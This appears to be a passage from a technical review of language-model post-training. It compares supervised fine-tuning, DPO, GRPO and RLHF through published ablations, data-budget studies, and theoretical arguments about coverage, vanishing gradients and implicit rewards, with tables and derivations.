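In the same study, the model also continued Shakespeare's sonnets from their first three lines, and its output was scored with chrF, which measures character overlap with the original text on a scale from 0 to 100. DPO followed SFT, with Shakespeare's lines as the chosen answers and the model's own as the rejected ones. DPO raised the score by at most 0.28 points, about one standard deviation of the SFT model's score across random seeds. There were only 131 training sonnets, so the small gain may be due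 more to the tiny dataset than to DPO.

The gain from the second stage also depended on how the researchers updated the model. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) saves memory by freezing the original parameters and training small added matrices. On the Quora task, DPO added 0.78 points after SFT with LoRA but only 0.18 after SFT on all the parameters. SFT with LoRA scored lower, at 87.70%, which perhaps left more for DPO to improve. Most of the larger ablations use LoRA, so they may overstate what a second stage adds when all the parameters are trained.

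Feng and Pilanci (2026), in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*, tested larger models, up to Llama-3.1-8B. Their paper introduces a method called COALA, which trains a small network on top of a frozen language model, and it uses SFT and DPO as baselines. They ran preference methods both from models with SFT on the task's data and from models without it. DPO alone, they report, often failed to beat a large SFT model and needed an SFT start to work well. (ORPO, a single-stage method, seemed to depend less on one.)

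They describe this result only in prose and give no scores for DPO alone, so the size of the gap is unknown. One of the models they tested "without SFT", Dolphin-2.6-7B, wasn't a base model because it had already been instruction-tuned. Their sample outputs suggest that DPO alone can teach a good deal. Llama-3.1-8B with DPO and no SFT answered a student's question about glucose with a clear numbered list. But when asked to continue a film review that began "After watching the film, I felt", it congratulated the user on enjoying *The Lion King* instead of continuing the review.

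For DPO after SFT, Feng and Pilanci do give scores. AlpacaEval 2 measures how often a judge model prefers an answer to a reference model's, adjusted for length. MT-Bench is a set of conversation questions that a judge model marks out of ten. For Llama-3.1-8B the two measures disagree:

| Training data | AlpacaEval 2 (%), SFT | AlpacaEval 2 (%), SFT then DPO | MT-Bench, SFT | MT-Bench, SFT then DPO |
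|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutoring conversations | 10.9 | 40.7 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Film reviews | 8.2 | 21.8 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| UltraFeedback (general requests) | 7.4 | 18.9 | 5.0 | 3.9 |

Whether the second stage helped depends on the test. DPO more than doubled the AlpacaEval win rate on every dataset, while the MT-Bench score stayed level or fell. Each MT-Bench score averages only twenty questions, so a drop from 3.5 to 3.1 may be noise. The drop on UltraFeedback is less likely to be noise, because Mistral-7B's MT-Bench score also fell there, from 3.6 to 1.9, while its win rate rose from 6.2% to 17.7%. The results of a survey of 107 people were consistent with AlpacaEval's. Choosing among answers from four methods, respondents picked DPO's 28.8% of the time on tutoring questions and SFT's 16.6%.

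### Splitting a fixed budget

A two-stage pipeline usually trains on more data than either stage would alone, so its advantage may come only from the extra data. *Balancing the Budget* (Raghavendra, Kang and Ritter, 2025) controlled for this by fixing the total number of annotated examples and varying the split between demonstrations and preference pairs. It tested demonstration shares of 100%, 75%, 50%, 25% and 0%, with totals of up to 20,000 examples, in more than 1,000 training runs. The main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, and the main preference method was DPO.

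The experiments covered four skills, each trained and tested separately. For summarizing Reddit posts and for general helpfulness, the score was how often GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. The standard tests IFEval and GSM8K measured the other two skills, following explicit instructions and grade-school mathematics.

With fewer than 1,000 examples in total, using only demonstrations worked best. As the total grew, the best share of demonstrations shrank, and with large totals the best results often came from one demonstration for every three preference pairs. In summarisation, helpfulness and mathematics, 5,000 examples at that ratio did about as well as 20,000 examples with three demonstrations for every pair.

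Training on 1,250 demonstrations and 3,750 preference pairs worked as well as training on 15,000 demonstrations and 5,000 pairs. Almost all of the additional data in the larger set was demonstrations, and it did not improve performance. The gains from demonstrations seem to diminish early, which would explain why the best split has a larger share of preference pairs as the budget grows.

The results also depended on the task. In mathematics, even the best split was only modestly better than SFT alone. With DPO alone, Llama models with 1 and 3 billion parameters improved little or not at all on any task. The 8-billion-parameter model improved at summarization and following instructions once it had enough preference pairs, but its gains in mathematics stayed small. Raghavendra and colleagues found similar patterns with another preference method, Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO).

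Comparing datasets by their number of examples assumes that a demonstration and a preference judgement cost the same. The team paid $0.0023 per demonstration and $0.0011 per judgement when they used GPT-4o to produce the mathematics data. Published estimates for human work are closer together, at $0.50 to $1.00 for a demonstration and $0.67 for a judgement. The team replotted their results for a range of prices, from demonstrations costing ten times as much as judgements to judgements costing five times as much as demonstrations. At most of these prices, it was better to buy some demonstrations first and then mostly judgements. Buying only demonstrations was better only for small budgets or when demonstrations were much cheaper than judgements.

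This design controls for the extra data but not the extra computation. A preference pair contains two answers, and DPO requires the reference model's probabilities for both, so training on 1,000 pairs takes more computation than training on 1,000 demonstrations. Annotation usually costs more than training at this scale, so the design is reasonable for someone planning a project, but it is less suited to explaining what each loss contributes.

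The mathematics budget also omits the 1,000 demonstrations used to train the copy of Llama-3.1-8B that generated the answers GPT-4o compared. A run labelled "no SFT" therefore still relied on demonstrations.

### The cold start and the format confound

Performance improved as the share of demonstrations fell, but dropped when it reached zero, most clearly in mathematics. Raghavendra and colleagues call this the cold-start problem. To see how much SFT was needed to fix it, they kept the total at 10,000 examples for Llama-3.1-8B and compared using 1,000, 100 and no demonstrations. Even these small amounts made a large difference in mathematics. They report that allocating under 10% of the budget to SFT improved performance by 15–20% on tests such as GSM8K. Gains on instruction following were more gradual.

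They then read each model's answers to the same 50 test questions. The prompt asked for numbered steps, then a marked last line containing only the number. The base model often ignored this and gave a word or a phrase with no working. After DPO on 10,000 pairs, the model wrote out more steps but didn't follow the exact layout, and its accuracy hardly improved. Its answers averaged 568 characters, compared with 457 in the training data, and many rambled. The model trained on 1,000 demonstrations and 9,000 pairs averaged 446 characters and used the correct layout.

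One question shows the difference. Two pairs of heels cost $5 less than a pair of boots. One pair of heels costs $33 and the other twice as much, so the boots cost $104. The base model answered $200 without showing any work. After SFT on 1,000 demonstrations, the model set out neat steps but subtracted the $5 instead of adding it and got $94. After DPO alone, it wrote numbered lines that repeated the same useless equation and never reached an answer. The model trained with both stages got $104.

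The gain on GSM8K doesn't by itself show that SFT teaches mathematics, because some of it may come from format. Format can matter in two ways, which the score doesn't separate. If the scoring expects the answer in a certain place, a model that puts it elsewhere loses marks even when the answer is right, and SFT only fixes the layout. Writing out the steps can also help a model reach the right number, because it can use the text of each step in the next, and then the format is part of the skill. The boots question suggests more than a layout problem, since the model with DPO alone gave no answer.

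DPO didn't teach the layout, even though the preference data rewarded it. GPT-4o scored each solution from 1 to 5, giving 4 to a correct solution with a flaw in its layout and 3 to a wrong one with perfect layout. Raghavendra and colleagues suggest that step-by-step answers are far from what the base model would write, and DPO penalises distance from its reference model. When they weakened the penalty by lowering $\beta$, DPO alone did only slightly better at mathematics, so the penalty is probably not the whole explanation.

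The source of the pairs may also be part of the explanation. Both answers in each pair came from a model that had already learned the layout, so in many pairs the chosen and rejected answers probably shared it. DPO trains on the difference between two answers, so whatever they share largely cancels out, whereas SFT raises the probability of everything in the demonstration, including the layout. A simpler possibility is that DPO alone didn't change the model enough. The learning rate for DPO was a tenth of the rate for SFT, which makes sense for refining a model that already answers well but may be too low for teaching a base model a new way to answer.

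Each explanation suggests a different remedy. If the problem comes from the penalty, one should change the reference model or $\beta$. If it comes from the pairs, one could collect comparisons of the base model's own answers, and if it comes from the learning rate, one could raise it. The ablation can't distinguish between these explanations, because adding 1,000 demonstrations would help in every case. It shows that SFT on a small number of demonstrations is enough, but not that SFT is the only fix. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, for example, learned its required layout from a template and a rule-based reward.

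### Changing the order of the stages

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared five training paths on three base models of seven or eight billion parameters. Besides SFT and DPO, they used GRPO, the reinforcement learning method behind R1-Zero, with eight answers to each prompt. GRPO scores each answer by subtracting the average of the eight rewards from that answer's reward and dividing by their standard deviation. It then makes answers with positive scores more likely and those with negative scores less likely. If six answers earn a reward of 1 and two earn 0, the six score about +0.6 each and the two about −1.7 each. If all eight earn the same reward, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

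All five paths began with SFT, which was used alone, before DPO, before GRPO, or before both in either order. According to Liu and colleagues, SFT teaches the model to answer with an option number, which the later stages and the evaluation both require. Before any training, the three base models chose the first option for at least 94.9% of the questions in every question set, so their answers couldn't be used to measure opinions. This is a sound reason to start with SFT, but the design can't show whether SFT has to come first. The design is also a plain case of the format confound, because SFT teaches the answer format that the test relies on.

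The training data came from American opinion surveys. Liu and colleagues kept questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers, and varied the share of examples that gave each group's answer. They measured how far the trained model exaggerated the mixture. If 70% of the examples favour one group and the model gives that group's answer 85% of the time, the amplification is 15 points. The table averages their scores over the three models and three ways of grouping people (party, education and religion), for questions that the training data covered.

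| Path | Method trained on the unbalanced data | Mean amplification (points) | Lowest and highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | SFT | 15.4 | 13.2, 17.3 |
| SFT, DPO | DPO | 16.5 | 13.6, 18.0 |
| SFT, GRPO | GRPO | 8.9 | 1.1, 15.2 |
| SFT, DPO, GRPO | GRPO | 4.4 | 0.2, 8.4 |
| SFT, GRPO, DPO | DPO | 12.9 | −5.7, 17.6 |

Liu and colleagues conclude from the last two rows that the order of DPO and GRPO matters. But only the final stage trained on the unbalanced mixture, and every earlier stage used an even one. Swapping the two methods therefore also changes which one trains on the unbalanced mixture, and that alone could produce much of the gap.

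Comparing paths with the same final method is fairer. Putting a balanced DPO stage before GRPO lowered the mean amplification from 8.9 to 4.4 points. Amplification fell for Llama and OLMo on all three groupings but rose by one to five points for Qwen on each. Putting a balanced GRPO stage before DPO lowered the mean from 16.5 to 12.9 points, but more than half of that drop came from Qwen on education. An earlier stage can evidently change the effect of a later one, but not in the same way for every model.

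The researchers offer a possible explanation for the low figure when GRPO comes last. After DPO, the model is so sure of its answers that it tends to pick the same option in all eight samples. The rewards then barely differ, so GRPO has little signal to train on. If this is right, the model is more balanced because it learned less from the final stage, not because the order is better.

A second experiment fits this explanation. The team made eleven SFT models with different political leanings from each of three base models, then tried to bring each one back to neutral by varying the mixture in the final stage. With DPO then GRPO, no mixture worked for four of the eleven Llama models, five of the Qwen models and eight of the OLMo models. With GRPO then DPO, no mixture worked for three Llama models and seven Qwen models, but every OLMo model could be brought back. With only one method after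 SFT, at most two of the eleven failed for any base model. But the two-method sequences were at a disadvantage, because their middle stage trained the model toward its original leaning again before the team tried to undo it.

By contrast, a second round of SFT on a nearly even mixture brought every model back to neutral. This is the closest these experiments come to testing a late SFT stage, and it suggests that such a stage could overwrite much of what came before. But the learning rate for SFT was forty times that for DPO and GRPO, so the larger steps may explain the result better than the type of loss does.

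None of these four studies trains a model on preferences first and demonstrations second, so none directly tests whether the order matters. A fair test would need to use the same data in both orders and show the model the answer format by some means other than SFT, perhaps with worked examples in the prompt. It would also need to tune each stage's learning rate separately for each order, because a rate chosen for refining an SFT model puts preference learning at a disadvantage when it goes first.

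## Theory: what the starting model must already be able to do

Adding a few demonstrations helped most in mathematics, where the base model seldom wrote out a full solution. We would expect this if preference learning and reinforcement learning only reweight the answers that the starting model already gives, because they could then do little with an answer it almost never gives. This is the strongest theoretical argument for a preparatory stage.

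### A good answer with a probability of one in a million

The model that maximises reward minus the KL penalty gives each answer a probability proportional to its reference probability times $e^{r/\beta}$. Suppose a good answer has a reference probability of one in a million, its reward is 1 higher than that of every other answer, and $\beta$ is 0.1. Its probability relative to the other answers grows by a factor of $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so its final probability is about 2.2%.

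A method that trains on the model's own samples has no direct evidence that an answer gets a higher reward until the model samples it. If the model produces the answer with probability $10^{-6}$ per sample, the chance that 1,000 samples contain it is $1-(1-10^{-6})^{1000}$, or about 0.1%. A 50% chance would take about 693,000 samples.

| Reference probability of the good answer | Probability at the optimum | Chance that 1,000 samples contain it |
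|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2.2% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 18% | 1.0% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 69% | 9.5% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 96% | 63% |

A preparatory stage that raises the answer's probability to one in a thousand therefore improves the second stage's optimum and gives that stage a fair chance of finding it. Lowering $\beta$ improves only the optimum. At $\beta = 0.05$ the factor is about 485 million, so the one-in-a-million answer would have 99.8% of the probability at the optimum, but it would be just as hard to find during training.

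"Answer" here must mean a class of acceptable answers, because even an excellent model assigns a tiny probability to any exact wording of a long reply. DPO on a fixed dataset avoids the sampling problem but has the same optimum, so the middle column still applies to it.

### When the rewards barely vary

One might hope to solve the problem by sampling more. Razin, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Vanishing Gradients in Reinforcement Finetuning of Language Models*, proved that a difficulty remains even with unlimited samples. Let $V(x;\theta)$ be the expected reward of the model's answers to a prompt $x$, with rewards between −1 and 1. They showed that

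$$\|\nabla_\theta V(x;\theta)\| \;\le\; 6\,L\,\gamma\;\mathrm{STD}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big]^{2/3}$$

The left side is the size of the expected gradient, which determines how much the prompt can change the model in one step. On the right, $L$ is the length of the answer in tokens, $\gamma$ measures how strongly the model's raw token scores respond to changes in its parameters, and STD is the standard deviation of the reward across the model's own answers. If those rewards are nearly equal, whether low or high, the gradient is close to zero.

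The reason is easiest to see in a model that gives each whole answer its own score $z_y$ and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The effect of one score on the expected reward, and its effect on the log-probability that SFT raises, are

$$\frac{\partial V}{\partial z_y} = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y)-V\big), \qquad \frac{\partial \log\pi(y)}{\partial z_y} = 1-\pi(y)$$

If a model gives an answer with probability one in a million, and the reward is 1 for that answer and −1 for every other, the derivative of expected reward with respect to the answer's logit is about 0.000002. If the same answer is an SFT demonstration, the derivative of its log-probability with respect to that logit is almost 1. Reinforcement learning weights each answer by how often the model gives it, while SFT pushes hardest on demonstrations to which the model assigns low probability.

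The theorem gives an upper bound, so varied rewards don't guarantee fast progress. It extends to proximal policy optimization (PPO), whose gradient equals the ordinary gradient at the start of each iteration. Adam, the usual optimiser, doesn't fix the problem, because it rescales the gradient of a whole batch, and prompts with uniform rewards still contribute almost nothing compared with the others.

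To see how often this happens, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned two small language models, GPT-2 and T5-base, on the seven text-generation datasets in the GRUE benchmark. In three datasets, many prompts had a low average reward and almost no variation in reward. One of these, NarrativeQA, asks questions about a passage, and the pretrained model often continued the passage instead of answering. Across NarrativeQA prompts, the correlation between the initial variation in reward and the change in reward during training was 0.48 for reinforcement learning and only 0.05 for SFT.

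To rule out poor sampling as the cause of those results, the team used classification tasks with so few labels that they could compute the expected gradient exactly. They first trained a model to spread its probability over several labels for each example, then rewarded one label. Reinforcement learning reached a high reward without difficulty when that label was in the model's original set. When it was not, reinforcement learning failed to reach a high reward in any reasonable time, while SFT did so quickly. For a simple linear model, they also proved that reinforcement learning needs time of at least the order of $1/\mathrm{STD}^2$, while SFT needs at most the order of $\ln(1/\mathrm{STD})$. In the one-in-a-million example, the standard deviation is 0.002, so these bounds are 250,000 and about 6, ignoring constants.

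An initial SFT stage raised the training reward on NarrativeQA, while higher learning rates, more random sampling and a bonus for varied output did not. Reinforcement learning reached a test reward of 0.116 on its own and 0.544 after SFT. With only 40% of the usual SFT steps and 1% of the labelled inputs, the later reinforcement learning still reached 96% of the reward it reached after full SFT. The shortened SFT stage also greatly reduced the number of prompts with uniform rewards, which supports the proposed explanation.

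These were small models, and none of the rewards came from human feedback. A reward model fitted to preferences gives graded scores, so two mediocre answers will usually score slightly differently. The problem may therefore be milder in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) than with pass-or-fail rewards, but those small differences may be mostly noise.

The theorem doesn't cover DPO. In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) argue separately that DPO depends on SFT. They plot the gradient of the DPO loss against the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers and find that its size and direction vary by region, so a model that weak SFT leaves in a bad region may learn slowly. The argument is qualitative and comes with no experiments. The plot also leaves out the reference model, which seems to weaken the argument. When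 the reference is a copy of the starting model, as it usually is, both probability ratios start at 1. The gradient with respect to each answer's log-probability therefore starts with magnitude $\beta/2$, whatever SFT did.

### Coverage for DPO and for RLHF

Theorists describe the overlap between the starting model's answers and the answers one wants as *coverage*. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, used it to show that DPO and RLHF make different demands on the reference model. Both conditions limit the same ratio:

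$$\max_{x,y}\;\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} \;\le\; C$$

*Global coverage* requires this for every possible model $\pi$. In effect, the reference model must give every answer a reasonable probability. *Local coverage* requires it only for models within a certain KL divergence of the reference.

With global coverage, DPO's objective value is below the best achievable value by at most on the order of $C_{\mathrm{global}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the average squared error of its implicit reward on the reference model's answers. The bound for RLHF has the same form, but it uses the error of the reward model and replaces $C_{\mathrm{global}}$ with $C_{\mathrm{local}}$, which is never larger.

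A case with three answers shows why DPO needs the stronger condition. Suppose the reference model gives the first two answers a probability of 0.5 each and the third none, and the first two have equal rewards. The best model is then the reference model. If the implicit reward is too low by 0.01 on both answers and $\beta = 0.1$, each answer's probability becomes $0.5 \times e^{-0.1}$, about 0.452, and the remaining 9.5% goes to the third answer. This makes the KL divergence from the reference model infinite. DPO compares the model with its reference only on answers in the dataset, so nothing in the loss prevents this. In RLHF, the KL penalty applies to whatever the model generates, so the model would incur the penalty as soon as it began to produce the third answer.

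Song and colleagues tested this explanation with HyPO, which adds to DPO a KL penalty computed on the model's own samples. With a 2.8-billion-parameter model summarizing Reddit posts, the win rate rose from 44.4% under DPO to 50.5% under HyPO, and the divergence from the reference model fell from 69 to 49. These results fit the theory, but they don't show what SFT contributes, because both methods started from the same SFT model.

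The separation is a worst-case result. It proves that a bad model can satisfy DPO's accuracy condition, but not that training will find that model. Local coverage is also a demanding condition. With rewards between −1 and 1 and $\beta = 0.1$, the RLHF guarantee requires coverage of every model within a divergence of 20 from the starting model. A model that puts all its probability on the one-in-a-million answer has a divergence of only 13.8, the natural logarithm of a million, so $C_{\mathrm{local}}$ is at least a million too. The analysis also assumes that reinforcement learning reaches the optimum of its objective, which the vanishing gradient puts in doubt.

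### Coverage before and during training

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Coverage Principle* that ordinary next-token prediction tends to give a model good coverage. Their *coverage profile* is the share of target answers that the model makes at least $N$ times less likely than the target distribution does. They prove that drawing about $N$ answers and keeping the best succeeds if and only if this share is low. They also prove that next-token training can improve coverage faster than it improves the loss. This suggests that pretraining alone could provide the coverage needed for any task well represented in the pretraining text.

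However, the loss is a poor guide to coverage. When Chen and colleagues trained models on a graph-reasoning task, the models' divergence from the data kept falling while coverage sometimes got worse. SFT minimises the same kind of loss, so more SFT could also lower the loss while reducing coverage. That may be one reason the InstructGPT team did better choosing its SFT model by reward-model score than by loss.

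Coverage also changes during the second stage. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) studies a form of DPO that collects new comparisons of the current model's answers in each round. For a simplified model, the paper shows that if each batch is large enough for the initial coverage, every round improves coverage and makes the next batch more informative. Reaching an error of $\varepsilon$ this way takes roughly $C\ln(1/\varepsilon)$ comparisons in total, where $C$ is the paper's measure of coverage. Any method limited to samples from the starting model needs at least about $C/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, that is about $4.6\,C$ against $10{,}000\,C$. Poor initial coverage means more comparisons under either method, but with fresh comparisons most of the extra ones are needed in the first rounds.

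Reinforcement learning can also lose coverage that the starting model had. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines coverage as the average number of draws needed to get a best answer. The paper constructs a problem where the starting model needs at most six draws on average, yet REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO and GRPO, makes the best answer exponentially rare before it recovers. This happens with exact gradients and with any strength of KL penalty, while the expected reward keeps rising.

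The softmax derivative above shows how this can happen. Suppose the best answer has a reward of 1 and a probability of 20%, a nearly equal one has a reward of 0.98 and a probability of 60%, and a bad one has a reward of 0 and the remaining 20%. Each answer's score changes by its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward, so one step of size 1 adds 0.042 to the best answer's score and 0.115 to that of the more common answer. The expected reward rises from 0.79 to 0.82, but the best answer's probability falls from 20% to 19.8%.

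A fixed penalty doesn't prevent the collapse, because a penalty weak enough to let the model improve also lets it drift. Huang and colleagues prove that repeatedly resetting the reference to the latest model does prevent it, if each round of training is accurate enough. Strong penalties then keep the model close to where it started each round, and the small improvements add up. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training included such resets. These results are awkward for theories of SFT because they mean that good coverage at the start doesn't guarantee success.

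### Where the threshold lies

The clearest attempts to measure how much coverage is enough use automatically checked rewards and small models, so they apply to preference learning only by analogy. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, trained language models from scratch on written records of puzzle games. In these games, a key usually opens a chest, but after the key fails twice, it is better to try another tool. The researchers varied how often the training games showed this switch, then applied GRPO.

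Near the threshold, most runs learned to switch either for every type of obstacle or for none. The best predictor was the expected number of groups of attempts in which at least one attempt would switch and win, calculated from the base model before training. With about 10 such groups expected, one run in ten succeeded; with about 35, half did; and with about 80, nine in ten did. When the switch appeared in at most one of 232 relevant decisions, none of 90 runs learned it, and training made it rarer still. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs at the one-in-232 level succeeded, close to the predicted 15.1.

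The apparently absolute limit may therefore depend on the number of samples, though the number needed can be enormous. If the figure of 35 held for large models, which nobody has shown, an answer with a probability of one in a million would need about 35 million samples, drawn in groups of 16, for even odds. R1-Zero's whole run generated about 5.3 million samples.

Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, tested what supervised examples add. Three small models learned two operations on strings of digits, rotating the string and increasing its first digit, until they could do each almost perfectly. Each test problem required a sequence of two to four operations that included both kinds. Some models first had SFT on 100 or 300 examples of such sequences, and then all had the same GRPO training. The table gives the percentage of single attempts that succeeded before and after GRPO.

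| Model | No sequence examples | 100 examples | 300 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0 → 0 | 6.4 → 45.2 | 75.1 → 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 0 → 47.6 | 54.8 → 97.9 | 96.0 → 98.9 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0 → 0 | 4.6 → 31.1 | 19.2 → 86.8 |

Being able to do the parts separately wasn't enough for reinforcement learning to work on either Qwen model, but it worked after training on 100 examples of combining them. Gemma improved without any such examples. It had solved none of the test problems before GRPO, but Qu found that it could solve 6 of 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts, which was apparently enough. A developer who checked only the test problems would have judged the SFT stage essential for all three models.

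*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) reports a similar contrast. A model that had first learned the correct derivation by SFT reached about 85% exact matches, compared with about 10% for the unmodified model. But in this case SFT had taught the same derivation that the later reward favoured, so it did more than make learning from that reward possible.

### Other ways to meet the condition

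This argument supports some kind of preparation when good answers are too rare, but that preparation need not be imitation of demonstrations. R1-Zero needed no SFT before reinforcement learning, presumably because pretraining had already made correct solutions common enough. The argument gives no reason to run SFT first on a model like that.

Changing the reward can also remove the need for a starting model that already produces correct answers fairly often. In *Post-Training with Policy Gradients*, Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu (2026) analyse a simplified language model with one correct answer per prompt. If the reward checks only the finished answer, the number of checks needed grows in proportion to one over the starting model's probability of producing that answer. For an answer of six tokens with ten options for each, a model that guesses at random succeeds on average once in a million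 attempts. If the reward instead checks every token as it is produced, the model needs about ten guesses per position, or 60 in all. Mousavi-Hosseini and Erdogdu prove that rewarding each step prevents the number of checks from growing exponentially with the answer's length.

When another model wrote the answers in a fixed preference dataset, Kim and colleagues note that their lower bound depends on that model's coverage rather than the starting model's. They also design a way of choosing which answers to compare that removes the dependence on coverage, again for a simplified model. In principle, then, better comparisons could achieve some of what people usually rely on SFT to do.

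The claim that later training "only reweights" answers also needs qualifying, because answers share parameters and training on some can change the probabilities of others. Song and colleagues describe three answers by two features each: (1, 0), (½, ½) and (0, 1). Suppose the first is best, but the data compare only the other two and favour the second. Training that raises the weight on the first feature and lowers the weight on the second by the same amount can change the probabilities from a third each to 67%, 24% and 9%. The best answer becomes more likely although it never appears in the data, and the preferred answer becomes less likely. Similarly, in one run of the puzzle games, the model never tried the new tool on a particular obstacle, but its probability of switching to the tool there rose by 93 percentage points because it had learned the general rule from other obstacles. The starting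 model may therefore need some success with a skill, but not on every problem that requires it.

The argument also only partly explains why supervised fine-tuning usually comes before reinforcement learning. It implies that the model must be able to produce good answers before reinforcement learning can reward them, but that requirement could also be met by adding demonstrations during the second stage for prompts where the model keeps failing.

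Above the threshold, coverage predicts little about the final model. Suppose two SFT models have the same coverage, each giving an acceptable answer in one of every ten draws on average. Nine-tenths of the first model's acceptable answers are terse, and nine-tenths of the second's are long. If the reward treats both styles alike, the optimum keeps each model's proportions, so the first becomes a mostly terse assistant and the second a mostly long-winded one.

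## Theory: whether both stages optimise the same thing

Coverage determines whether the second stage can succeed, but a theory of the combined result must also specify what each stage optimises. In *Implicit Reward as the Bridge*, Wang and colleagues claim to prove that SFT fits an implicit reward, just as DPO does. If they are right, the two stages perform the same kind of optimisation on different kinds of data, and any reason for separating them must come from the data or from how training runs.

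### From imitation to the SFT loss

The derivation starts from imitation learning. Suppose an expert wrote the demonstrations, and let $\pi_E(y\mid x)$ be the probability that the expert gives answer $y$. The aim is a model whose distribution of answers matches the expert's. An *f-divergence* measures how far apart two distributions $P$ and $Q$ are:

$$D_f(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y Q(y)\, f\!\left(\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}\right), \qquad f \text{ convex},\; f(1)=0$$

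Each choice of $f$ gives a different measure. The KL divergence uses $f(u)=u\log u$. The *total variation* distance uses $f(u)=\tfrac12|u-1|$ and equals half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. If the expert gives two answers 90% and 10% of the time and the model gives them 70% and 30% of the time, the total variation is 0.2.

Wang and colleagues add a KL penalty for leaving the base model, which serves as the reference. Earlier work on imitation used a bonus for randomness here, but they worried that spreading probability over the whole vocabulary would damage what the model learned in pretraining. They work token by token. The steps are easier to follow for whole answers to a single prompt, where the objective is

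$$\min_{\pi}\; D_f(\pi\,\|\,\pi_E) + \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]$$

The next step turns the divergence into a search over rewards. Every convex function $f$ has a *convex conjugate*, $f^*(t)=\max_u\{tu-f(u)\}$, and one can recover $f$ from it by the same operation. Substituting this into the divergence introduces a new function that gives every answer a score. Call the negative of that score $r$, a reward that is high for answers the expert gives more often than the model does. The problem is convex in one direction and concave in the other, so the order of the two searches can be swapped:

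$$\max_{r}\Big\{-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}\big[f^*(-r)\big] \;-\; \max_{\pi}\big(\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}[\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}]\big)\Big\}$$

The inner maximisation is the RLHF objective. Its maximum is $\beta\log Z(x)$, and the model that achieves it satisfies the relation that DPO uses, $r=\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z(x)$. Each candidate reward therefore corresponds to one model, so a search over rewards becomes a search over models.

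It remains to choose $f$. Wang and colleagues pick total variation, and they take its conjugate to be the identity, $f^*(t)=t$. Then $-f^*(-r)$ is simply $r$, the terms in $\log Z$ cancel, and the quantity to maximise is

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[r]-\beta\log Z(x) \;=\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi(y\mid x)] \;-\; \beta\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_E}[\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)]$$

The last term doesn't depend on the model being trained. What remains is the log-probability of the expert's answers, and maximising that is SFT.

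Wang and colleagues conclude that SFT is a special case of learning an implicit reward, with the same relation between reward and model as in DPO. They also conclude that the KL penalty disappears from the gradient, because the reference model appears only in a constant. They see this as a defect of SFT, since nothing holds the model near its base, and propose a lower learning rate or a different $f$ that keeps the reference model in the gradient.

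### The limit that the derivation drops

The weak step in the proof by Wang and colleagues is its use of the conjugate of total variation. They cite *f-GAN* for their conjugates. In that paper, Nowozin, Cseke and Tomioka (2016) give this conjugate as $t$ only for $t$ between −½ and ½, and they warn that any use of a conjugate must respect its domain. The proof includes this restriction on the reward for a few lines and then drops it, and the table of conjugates by Wang and colleagues also omits the domains.

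The following objection is the present author's own, not a published criticism. The limit on the identity $f^*(t)=t$ follows from the definition, $f^*(t)=\max_{u\ge 0}\{tu-\tfrac12|u-1|\}$. At $t=0.3$ the maximum lies at $u=1$ and equals 0.3, which matches the identity. At $t=0.6$ the expression grows without bound as $u$ increases, so the conjugate is infinite. At $t=-0.6$ the maximum lies at $u=0$ and equals −0.5 instead of −0.6.

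One can also ask which $f$ really does have the unrestricted identity as its conjugate. Recovering it gives

$$f(u)=\max_{t}\{tu-t\}=\max_t\; t\,(u-1)=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } u=1\\ \infty & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

This measure of mismatch is zero if the model agrees exactly with the expert and infinite otherwise. Only the expert itself has a finite score, and its KL divergence from the base model is fixed, so the KL penalty has no effect, whatever the value of $\beta$. On this reading, the KL term vanishes because the derivation replaces total variation with an unstated requirement of exact agreement.

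Restoring the limit on rewards changes the training method to SFT with a cap on how far the model can move from the base model. Rewards between −½ and ½ can differ by at most 1, so the odds of one answer against another can rise or fall by a factor of at most $e^{1/\beta}$. Suppose the base model gives two answers 50% each and the expert gives the first 90% of the time. Ordinary SFT would train the model to give the first answer 90% of the time, but with $\beta = 1$ the cap limits it to about 73%.

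| $\beta$ | Largest change in odds | First answer, total variation with the limit | First answer, SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 22,026 times | 90% | 90% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 times | 88% | 90% |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 90% |
| 2 | 1.6 times | 62% | 90% |

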